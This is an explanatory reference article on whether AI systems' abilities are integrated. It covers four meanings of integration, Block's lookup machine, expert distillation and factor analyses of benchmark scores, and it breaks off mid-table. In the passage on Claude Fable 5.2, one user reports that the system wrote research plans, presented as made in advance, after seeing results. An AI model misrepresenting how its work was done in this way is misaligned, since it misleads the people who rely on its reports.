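# Whether the abilities of AI systems are integrating, and what evidence would show it

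## The claim that AI abilities are combining

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs many kinds of task, whereas narrow AI performs one task or a few similar ones. The best-known general-purpose systems, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can each translate a letter, summarise a report, analyse a spreadsheet or write a computer program. In 2015, a business would have had to buy separate products for most of these tasks.

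Many people infer from this change that a general capability is already forming, because abilities that used to occur separately now occur together in one system. The writer Robin Sloan, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, argued that engineers trained every earlier landmark of the field, from the Mark I Perceptron to the protein-structure program AlphaFold, for a particular purpose, whereas language models (programs that learn by predicting text) unexpectedly turned out to be general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued at more length in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the leading models could do almost any information task that people can pose in words and whose results they can measure, including tasks the designers never had in mind. Executives of Nvidia and OpenAI declared in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived,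 though neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted.

The claim is about the range of an AI system's abilities, whatever its level of skill. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser explains the distinction by contrasting a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general.

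The opposing claim is that one system performs all these tasks because its developers gathered data for each: bilingual text for translation, contracts and court opinions for legal reading, and public code and automatically graded exercises for programming. They then put the resulting skills in the same system. If so, a new ability requires new data, a gain in programming barely affects translation, and the system fails at tasks for which nobody supplied examples. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" hold a strong version of this view. They argue that the models only recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems.

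Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego reject the parrot argument in a comment for *Nature*, which Johnson summarised for the university. They take general intelligence to be breadth across domains together with strong performance within them, and they find both in current models. Yet one of the four, Leon Bergen, concedes that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. Without one, the dispute is hard to settle, because both sides expect to see a long list of accomplishments. The word "combining" is also ambiguous. It can mean that one system has many abilities, that a single underlying ability drives them, that the system uses several in one task, or that engineers have connected separate programs.

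### From single-purpose programs to one model

Early AI programs each handled one kind of task. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, SYSTRAN translated text, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many numerical connections, were at first just as specialized because of how they were trained. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* (2024), a commentary in the *Journal of Intelligence*, describes the training process. A developer specifies an objective in mathematical form, the program receives a score against it, and training changes the program's internals to raise the score. A program scored on winning at Go becomes a strong Go player but cannot play chess.

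A language model also has one objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage of text. Predicting what follows "40 chairs at €25 each come to" requires multiplication, and predicting the second half of a bilingual brochure requires knowledge of the other language. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas regards next-word prediction as a special kind of task because it requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and because a model that has mastered it can attempt anything a user can describe. The 2024 commentary notes that one could still call such a model narrow because it optimises a single thing, even though it performs an open-ended number of tasks.

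Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also observe that large models can translate between pairs of languages for which the training data held no example translations. Something must carry over from the pairs they did see, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a model is only a store of separate skills. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first. His objection is about learning efficiency, but it also fits the opposing claim that abilities remain separate, because if they supported one another strongly, one might expect each further ability to need less data.

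Developers call this first phase pre-training and its product a base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. Before any further training, and with at most eight worked examples in the prompt, that base model scored 90.1 on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), 92.6 on GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) and 76.8 on HumanEval (short programming exercises). So the model had considerable breadth before anyone trained it for particular jobs. It is less clear how much of that breadth is skill, since researchers published all three tests in 2020 and 2021 and the questions may well be in the training text.

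Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

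DeepSeek's post-training looks, at first sight, like the opposing claim turned into an engineering plan. The company took the base model and trained a separate expert from it for each domain, among them mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each expert went through fine-tuning on examples from its domain and then reinforcement learning with rewards specific to that domain. More than ten such experts then served as teachers for one student model, by a method called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities for each next token towards those of the teachers. In symbols, training minimises

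L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student's probability distribution over next tokens, π_Eᵢ is the distribution of expert i, D_KL measures how far the first departs from the second, and wᵢ is the weight that the developers give to that expert. The intended effect is that the student follows the mathematics expert on mathematics and the coding expert on code.

*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni as another model that learned from domain experts. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the experts that reinforcement learning produces as far ahead in their own domain and far behind in the others, although all of them start from the same base model. When the researchers simply added together the parameter changes of a mathematics expert and a coding expert, using a 7-billion-parameter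 model, the result did worse than the mathematics expert on AIME25, a competition test. Their more careful merging method produced a single model that was more accurate on average than either expert.

*Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. One student model trained on 20 billion tokens from a mixture of domains. Four others each trained on about 5 billion tokens from a single domain, and the researchers then combined them into one model using a fixed weighted average. The merged model did better, especially on tests of specialised skills. The researchers attribute this to the mixed student spending fewer of its updates on the mathematics and code that the tests measure. This single comparison used a small model, so it supports only the modest conclusion that developers can build breadth out of separately trained parts. It does not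 show that the parts stay separate inside the finished model.

The other side can also point out that the experts all depend on a shared base. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) stresses that later supervised training works well only on a sufficiently large base model that has already learned to predict text. This leaves open whether the shared base is itself a general ability or a very large collection of particular ones, which is the original question applied to an earlier stage of training.

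### The contract memo

Suppose a furniture maker buys hinges for €480,000 a year from a supplier in Portugal, and the supplier sends a new contract in Portuguese. An AI system translates the contract, finds the clause that changes costs, calculates how much money is at stake and writes a one-page memo for the purchasing manager.

The clause ties the price to an inflation index, and the figure in the memo depends on how a short phrase in it is translated. If the supplier may pass on the rise in the index *no que exceder 3%*, only the part above 3 per cent counts, and an 8 per cent rise costs the buyer €24,000 a year. If the text has *se exceder 3%*, the supplier may pass on the whole rise once it exceeds 3 per cent, and the same rise costs the buyer €38,400.

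To judge what a good memo proves, we need to know whether an AI model or an AI system produced it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two terms ambiguous in many of them. They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the design that connects them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By these definitions, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Bengio and colleagues point out that ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with web access and other software.

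Chat products commonly ran a second, small model for tasks such as deciding whether a question needed a web search. DeepSeek-V4's main model now does this work itself, prompted by special markers in its input. DeepSeek made the change for speed and to avoid maintaining an extra model, so this sort of consolidation is not evidence of a discovery about intelligence.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" to mean, roughly, an AI system that can plan towards a goal, carry out several steps whose results are uncertain, and act on its surroundings by creating files, using the web or delegating work, with little or no human oversight. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions, and it can greatly affect performance. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar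 interactive puzzles, with a standard harness, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

For the memo, it matters whether the model did the multiplication or the harness passed it to a calculator. It also matters who divided up the job. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) usefully distinguishes a hint from outside, which is part of the task, from an intermediate prompt written by the system's own controller, which is a product of the system. A manager who types "now look for price adjustment clauses" has done some of the work. If the harness generated the same sentence unprompted, that work counts as the system's, though perhaps not as the model's alone.

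If the system wrote a good memo without help, with the right clause and figure, that would show it can do several kinds of work, at least once. It would also be fair evidence that the system used the result of one step in the next, because €24,000 is hard to reach from a translation that lost the meaning of *no que exceder*.

It would prove much less about how the model did the work. Price adjustment clauses are formulaic, and the model may have trained on thousands of them, with commentary and sample calculations. It may even have trained on this one. If the contract came from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare systems, the training data could have included the test items or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* also warns that two systems can perform alike by different methods,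 some of which people would regard as shortcuts.

The manager could infer more from the same memo if a human lawyer had written it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig note that when a person passes a well-made professional exam, others reasonably assume the person is competent at a range of related tasks, because in people the two usually go together. They acknowledge that a model's training may have aimed narrowly at the exact kinds of question on the exam, even though this counts against their side of the argument. The remedy is to vary the task, for example by using a clause with an unfamiliar mechanism or a contract in a less common language, or by removing the calculator. A system whose results hold up under such changes has earned some of the trust that the lawyer gets by default.

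Users already report work of this breadth. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing in November 2026, describes an entrepreneurship professor's trials of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Following his instructions, the system reconstructed a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It did the research, writing, design and code itself, and used other agents to criticise the text and check facts. The professor's checks found no major errors, but the first version was dull, and the system did not notice this until he complained. In a second project it produced a 182-page economics paper with a clever design, but it wrote some of its plans, supposedly made in advance, after it had seen earlier results. These are one user's impressions, without a control or a count of failures. They make it hard to deny that the system can do many kinds of work, but they also suggest that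 it can do each part of a job competently and still misjudge the whole.

### Why forecasters need an answer

Forecasters who want to predict what AI will do next year rely mostly on scores from separate tasks. Suppose a forecaster knows how well a model translates, answers questions about contracts, does arithmetic and writes business prose, and the furniture maker asks whether it can hand over its supplier contracts. If one underlying ability drives all four scores, they help predict how the model will do on an untested fifth task, such as reading a Finnish lease, and a rise in one score is a sign of progress in the others. If the four abilities are separate, the scores are almost no help in predicting how the model will handle the lease. They also don't show whether the model can produce the memo, because none of the four tests measures whether it carries the right meaning from the translation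 into the arithmetic.

The best-established regularity in the field is that a model's text predictions improve smoothly, along a power law, as developers increase its size, data and computation in the right proportions. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) specifies that this holds for data from the same distribution as the training data. An ordinary supply contract probably falls within that distribution, but an unusual one that comes with a manager's half-stated priorities may not. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" of this kind, in which performance on tests before release often seems to overstate a system's practical usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

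A forecaster who wrongly assumes that abilities are linked will expect the furniture maker to automate its contract work sooner than it will. Ignoring a link that does exist may be the larger mistake, because the forecaster would then predict automation too late for contracts, leases and many other kinds of work at the same time.

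## Four things integration can mean

When people call an AI system's abilities integrated, they can mean any of four things: breadth, shared ability, composition or assembly. This division is a working scheme for this reference, not an established taxonomy, although the distinction between breadth and shared ability is close to the one that *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) draws between "generality" and "realism".

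### The definitions

Breadth means that one system performs many kinds of task, whatever produces the performance. Dhar and colleagues, who call this generality, write f_M(t) for the score of model M on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the average over all the tasks in an environment Q:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

An average score can hide how many kinds of task a system does well. If ten kinds of task occur equally often, a system that scores 0.5 on all ten has the same average as one that scores 1 on five and 0 on the rest. It is simpler to set a standard, say 0.8, and count the kinds of task on which a system reaches it. The first system then has a breadth of zero and the second a breadth of five. Any such count depends on who drew up the list of tasks, because a list that treats forty language pairs as forty kinds of task will make an ordinary translation program look very broad.

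A shared ability is one underlying capacity that causes performance on several kinds of task. In the notation of Dhar and colleagues, the score on task t is g_t(I(M)), where I(M) is a list of k numbers that describes the model's underlying capacity and g_t converts that list into a score. This formula alone excludes almost nothing. With ten tasks, I(M) can be the list of the ten scores and each g_t can return the score for its own task, so every system has an "underlying capacity". The idea has content only if a few numbers account for many tasks in some regular way, and if changing the capacity would change performance on several of them. A shared ability can be narrow. A pocket calculator that multiplies by repeated addition uses the same circuit to add and to multiply, but it can only do arithmetic.

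Composition means using several abilities in one task, where the output of one feeds another. A machine that reads the handwritten amounts on cheques and adds them up composes two abilities but has hardly any breadth. In the contract memo, the calculation has to use the translated clause. If the translation is altered to let the supplier pass on the whole rise in the index, the figure in the memo should change from €24,000 to €38,400. If it stays at €24,000, the system didn't calculate it from the translated clause.

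Assembly means joining separate models, tools or agents into a larger system that does what no part does alone. The system's design usually shows whether it is an assembly. A voice-controlled kitchen timer, which joins a speech recogniser to a clock, is an assembly with almost no breadth. Composition can occur without assembly, as when a single model translates a clause and then calculates from its own translation.

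That leaves breadth without a shared ability, which is what critics of general capability believe they are seeing. Dhar and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that this is possible. Three engineers each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for the best average over all three sports. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The third assumes that a single "athletic intelligence" lies behind all three sports and cannot find one that fits their conflicting demands. The first engineer succeeds without making either assumption. But Dhar and colleagues describe the successful robot as having a representation that transfers flexibly across all the sports, which sounds a lot like a shared ability. The example shows that an engineer can build a shared ability without believing in one, but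 it doesn't show that a system can have breadth without one.

### Four test cases

Suppose a company sells an assistant that handles forty kinds of request, each with its own specialised program, such as one for Portuguese translation, one for arithmetic and one for questions about contracts. A switchboard reads each request and forwards it to the matching program. The assistant has a breadth of forty. It is also an assembly, because the programs together cover a range that none of them covers alone, but it is the weakest kind, because it handles no single request better than one of the programs would. It does no composition. If the purchasing manager asks for the memo, the switchboard sends the contract to the translation program and returns a translation. The manager would have to do the composing, by pasting the translation into a second request and the price clause into a third.

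The switchboard takes part in every task, so if it starts to misdirect requests, all forty scores fall together. A faulty power supply would have the same effect. Neither affects how good the translation is once the request has reached the right program. It therefore seems sensible to count a common cause as a shared ability only if it helps perform the tasks themselves, and by that standard the assistant has no shared ability.

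The philosopher Ned Block went further and described a machine that converses by doing little more than looking up stored replies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he asks us to imagine every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A large team picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. When a judge types sentence A, the machine picks at random a string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the judge types.

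Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He uses the case to support psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already sketched such a machine in 1956, as Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*.

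Within its hour, the machine has as much breadth as anyone could want from a text system. The same search procedure produces every answer, but like the switchboard, it doesn't affect how good the answers are. Correcting a bad entry in the table leaves every other entry unchanged. The machine can also pass tests of composition. It can produce the memo with the figure of €24,000, and if the judge changes the clause, it will produce €38,400, because the programmers stored an answer for that case too. No amount of questioning distinguishes it from a system that does the sum. Composition as defined above is therefore a claim about the process, and success on combined tasks is evidence for it but not proof.

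McDermott (2013) disputes the toaster verdict in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He argues that nobody would have to write the table by hand. If scientists had a computational model of a mind, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table, much as programmers often store results to save recalculating them. He concludes that we should then grant the table whatever mental states we grant the model. He may be right about intelligence, but we can apply the four definitions without settling that. If a general capacity produced the table, it did so before the conversation began, and nothing like it operates when the machine answers.

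A more ordinary case is a person who is fluent in Portuguese and English but translates badly. She can explain to a Portuguese colleague what *no que exceder 3%* ("on the part above 3%") means, and she can draft a faultless price clause in English. But when she translates the contract, she writes "if it exceeds 3%", which costs her employer €14,400 a year. She has both component abilities, which may well rest on a single talent for language, but she does not reliably use the result of one in the other. So neither breadth nor a shared ability guarantees composition.

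One might object that translation is a third skill, which she never learned. A rough test is to have her first write what the clause means in plain Portuguese, then put that explanation into English. If the mistake disappears, she had the other two skills but lacked the connection between them. If it remains, the objection is probably correct.

The last case is an office in which a translator, a lawyer, an accountant and a writer work under a manager. The manager splits up the contract job, the translation goes to the lawyer, the lawyer's reading of the clause goes to the accountant, and the writer turns the results into a memo. The office has breadth, assembly and composition. Unlike the switchboard, it passes results from one specialist to the next. Its tasks need no shared ability, so if the accountant falls ill, the translations are as good as before. But the manager's skill at dividing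 up work and noticing mistakes affects the quality of every job, so an office with a brilliant manager and average specialists might owe much of its performance to that one capacity. Some researchers take the office seriously as a model for AI and use the term "patchwork AGI" for a general capability that would arise from many specialised agents working together.

### The argument from breadth

People who infer a general capacity from a long list of accomplishments are usually relying on an argument of this form:

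1. The system does many tasks well.
2. Doing many tasks well requires a general capacity.
3. Therefore the system has a general capacity.

Shieber finds the same structure in the usual argument for the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The argument is that a machine that passes produces sensible replies, that anything that produces sensible replies is intelligent, and that the machine is therefore intelligent.

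In both arguments, the conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise can be tested, and a modest number of tests can support it very well. Shieber compares the problem to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at random. Suppose a system has a general capacity for some range of questions if it can answer at least half of them, and we ask it k questions drawn at random from that range. The probability that a system below this level gets more than three-quarters of the sample right is less than e^(−k/16). For 100 questions that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. The calculation assumes that the questions are drawn at random from the whole range, which benchmark designers cannot easily do, and that the system has not seen them before. Even perfect sampling would only measure the breadth of the system's abilities, without showing what causes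 it.

The argument therefore depends on what "general capacity" means in the second premise. If it means the capacity to do many tasks, the premise is true by definition and the conclusion repeats the first premise. The conclusion adds something new only if the phrase means an ability shared across tasks, and someone would then have to explain why doing many tasks would require one.

If the premise is about every conceivable system, Block's machine is a counterexample, because it has no shared ability and still does every task that anyone can pose and complete in an hour of typing. The switchboard covers only forty tasks, but a software company could build it this year, so it is a counterexample even if the premise is only about systems that are practical to build.

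Block also tells a story about a man named Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board, so he appears to play brilliantly but only echoes their play. A critic could say that a language model's legal analysis likewise echoes the lawyers whose texts it trained on. Block would not accept this without further evidence. He says that a machine's intelligence does not belong to its makers merely because they built it, and that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. Whether a language model is closer to Jones or to such a learner depends on how it arrives at its answers, and we cannot learn that from the breadth of its accomplishments.

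### What storage and training limits rule out

The standard reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Block himself assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he called arbitrary, and calculated that a conversation of 100 sentences would give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) considers a much shorter conversation of 100 words, for which a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, against roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block suggested that Basic English, a simplified English of 850 words, would make his machine more feasible, but by Choi's method the machine would still need about 10²⁹³ entries.

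Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned the question round and calculated how long such a machine could last. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, or about 16.7 bits per second. The number of possible conversations then doubles with every further bit, so each extra second of conversation multiplies the storage requirement by about 100,000. A store of S bits lasts for

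t = log₂(S) / 16.7 seconds.

A sphere one mile in radius, filled with memory at a terabit per cubic centimetre, could hold a lookup table for 5.6 seconds of conversation. A store the size of the universe, at a density far beyond what is physically plausible, could cover about 37 seconds, and a universe ten times as old would add less than one second. Once Shieber allows for the time that signals need to cross the store, the limit falls to about 27 seconds.

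Training also limits how many answers a model could look up, because someone has to supply them. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. Even if every token were a whole word and no sentence were repeated, that would be about 1.65 trillion sentences of 20 words. By Block's arbitrary figure, this is about one in 600 of the meaningful sentences of that length, and the share of possible conversations would be smaller still. So a model that responds sensibly to most new sentences cannot be finding them in its training text.

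Block replies to the objection from physics that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he presented it as a refutation of a claim about the concept of intelligence. This seems right as a point about concepts, and Shieber concedes it. But it is of little use to a critic of present AI systems, which have to fit in a data centre. Shieber therefore adds to the second premise the condition that the system must give sensible replies without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block objects that this condition refers to what happens inside the system, so adopting it already means accepting psychologism. He also suspects that the human brain might fail a strict version of the condition, because our own methods may only postpone the exponential growth for long enough to be useful.

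What must a system contain if it cannot contain the whole table? Choi answers with arithmetic. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, to use an example from *Representation in large language models* (2025), cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. There are infinitely many multiplication problems, so a finite rulebook that handles all of them must contain a procedure. Choi builds a measure on this point. The intelligence density of a system S is

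I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C(S) is the length of its complete description. A system memorises if C has to grow with the number of outputs, and it knows a domain if C stays fixed while N grows without limit. The criterion is strict. An electronic circuit that correctly adds any two 64-digit binary numbers does not know addition in this sense, because longer numbers require a larger circuit, whereas a short program for adding with carries does.

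Training can apparently move a system from memorising examples to using a general method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which a model learning modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) first memorised the examples, then developed a general method, and finally discarded what it had memorised.

This is a strong case against pure look-up, but it falls well short of supporting the second premise, because it works one domain at a time. Choi's argument shows that the rulebook needs a procedure for arithmetic. He extends it to geography, history and every other open-ended part of conversation. In each case he concludes that the rulebook needs some procedure, but it does not follow that the procedures have anything in common. A rulebook with forty separate chapters, each with its own compact method, satisfies every limit on storage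 and training. That rulebook is the switchboard, so the reply to Block does not rule the switchboard out.

The limits also allow for something between a table and a procedure. Block suggested a hybrid machine, with a small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks for everything else. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a similar sceptical view of language models, on which they memorise large amounts of text and use shallow rules of thumb to apply it to new questions. Since real users often ask similar things, such a system might be able to answer many of their questions.

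A better argument for a shared ability is that separate methods need more storage and training data as the variety of tasks grows, while a method that serves many kinds of task needs no more than before. People type many more than forty kinds of request into a chat window, so a developer with a fixed budget should expect training to favour common methods wherever the tasks allow them. Greater breadth therefore makes a shared ability more likely, but it does not show how many tasks share a method, or whether the result is one capacity or several dozen. Showing that takes evidence other than the number of tasks a system can do.

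### What each meaning predicts

The four meanings lead to different expectations about six kinds of evidence, though some of the differences are easy to miss. Scores that rise together across many AI systems, for example, may reflect a shared ability or developers' tendency to improve everything at once. Each column below describes a system that has the property in its heading and as little as possible of the other three. Real systems can have several of these properties, and an observation helps distinguish them only where the entries in its row differ.

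| Evidence | Breadth | Shared ability | Composition | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated scores | No firm prediction; scores rise together only if developers work on all the tasks | Systems that are better at one task tend to be better at the others that use the ability | No prediction for separate tests; scores on combined tasks follow scores on the steps | Scores follow the parts; a new part changes only the tasks that use it |
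| Transfer | Training on one task leaves the others about where they were | Training that strengthens the ability improves several tasks, including some outside the training | A better first step improves the final result but not the other steps on their own | Training one part leaves the other parts unchanged |
| Combined tasks | The system may pass every step separately and still fail the whole | The ability may help with each step but does not guarantee that results pass between them | The system succeeds about as often as its success on the separate steps would suggest | The system succeeds if the connections carry the right results between parts |
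| Internal mechanisms | Separate mechanisms are enough | The same mechanism contributes to several tasks, and damage to it harms all of them | An intermediate result exists, and altering it alters the answer | Engineers can identify the parts and the messages between them; each part may work in any way |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Performance drops sharply outside the range of the training | Performance holds up wherever the ability applies | The system manages new combinations of familiar skills but not new skills | The system copes if an existing part fits the task or a controller can combine several |
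| Whole jobs | The system does pieces of the job and a person joins them | The system does many pieces well, but may still lose track of the whole | The system completes linked steps, with more risk of error as the chain grows | The system completes the job if some part of it divides the work and checks the results |

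## Do scores on different tests rise together, and why?

Much of the evidence for a shared ability comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for studying people. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single hidden variable affects all the scores and called it *g*, for general intelligence. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many human cultures and in dogs, orangutans and deer.

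Psychologists use correlations to measure how closely scores on two tests rise together. A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means that they lie exactly on a falling one, and a value near 0 means that the score on one test is little help in guessing the score on the other. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. When every pair of tests in a set has a correlation above zero, psychologists call this a positive manifold.

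### How to measure a general factor

Five tests form ten pairs and twelve tests form 66, so a list of correlations soon becomes hard to read. Principal component analysis condenses it. The analyst first rescales every test's scores to have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so that a test doesn't count for more merely because its scale is wider. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across test-takers, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and the analyst continues until there are as many components as tests.

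Suppose five tests all correlate with one another at 0.8. Since no test differs from the rest, the best weights are equal, at 1/√5 each. The variance of the weighted sum is then one-fifth of the total of the 25 entries in the table of correlations, which holds five 1s (each test with itself) and twenty 0.8s:

(5 × 1 + 20 × 0.8) / 5 = 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2

The five rescaled tests have a total variance of 5, so the first component accounts for 4.2/5, or 84 per cent of it. The other four components account for 4 per cent each. For K tests that all correlate at r, the share of the first component is

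[1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

By this formula, four unrelated tests would still have a first component with a share of 25 per cent. In a small sample the share would be larger, because some of the tests would correlate by chance. Researchers allow for this with parallel analysis. They generate random scores for the same number of test-takers and tests, usually many times, and keep a component only if it is larger than 95 per cent of the corresponding components in the random data.

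Many of the studies below use factor analysis, a closely related method that separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each. The percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable, but both measure how far a single dimension, called the general factor, accounts for differences in scores.

A general factor is a statistic, and it may not correspond to anything inside the test-taker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the first component of a set of test scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes people to do well or badly. Only psychological *g* would be a shared ability. Psychometric *g* is like the consumer price index, which summarises thousands of prices without causing any of them to rise.

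### What researchers have found in AI models

Studies of AI analyse models' scores on benchmarks instead of people's scores on mental tests. Early studies disagreed about how many factors there are. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension (33 per cent of the variance), language modelling, or how well a model predicts text (31 per cent), and reasoning (17 per cent).

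Burnell and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer questions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). This seems to count against the idea that one ability drives all the scores, though the lower language modelling scores may reflect what developers last trained the model to do, since instruction tuning deliberately moves a model away from merely predicting text. The sample was small for so many tasks, and they acknowledged that the three factors fitted the data rather poorly, although a second statistical method produced much the same three.

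In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between scores on 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people.

Part of that difference arises because a model's scores contain less random error than a person's, and random error lowers correlations. A model does not get tired and can answer thousands of questions. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two short tests made from the same elementary mathematics exam, even though they should have been the most likely to measure the same thing.

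The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the 12 came from the MMLU exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor, so they declined to call it artificial general intelligence. They also left open whether the models have something like intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired from training.

More recent models show a general factor at least as strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance and was strongly related to all ten benchmarks.

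*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the same company's leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had enough scores for 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of these had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that need several steps and tools, such as dealing with a bank's customers. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming and similar skills. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance. The work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

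The research institute Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and programming. (One paragraph of Epoch's page reverses the two figures, but the page's introduction and Epoch's newsletter give them in the order used here.) If abilities in different fields varied independently from model to model, the second figure would be close to zero. Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, so some of the correlations are based on very few observations.

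There may also be smaller factors besides the large one. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variance in another collection of scores, but up to three components passed the parallel analysis. Zhu cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors, and notes that the number depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep. The number of factors is therefore not a count of the abilities that models have.

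Such counts can also miss abilities. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that an ability cannot appear as a dimension if the benchmarks do not test it, or if the models hardly differ in it. If every model translated ordinary contracts perfectly, translation would not show up in the analysis. The ability to carry a translated clause correctly into a calculation would not show up either, because most of these benchmarks do not test anything like it.

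### Why scores might rise together

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme statistical models of benchmark scores. In one, each benchmark measures its own ability and the abilities are uncorrelated. In the other, a single factor accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. The scores clearly rule out the first model. But there is no reason to expect uncorrelated scores even if translation and programming are separately trained skills, because other things can make both improve together.

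Money is one reason scores on different tests can rise together. Suppose three laboratories each build a model that can translate and program. The two skills have nothing in common, so spending on one never helps the other, and each unit of spending on a skill raises its score by 20 points.

| Laboratory | Units spent on each skill | Translation score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 20 |
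| B | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 60 |

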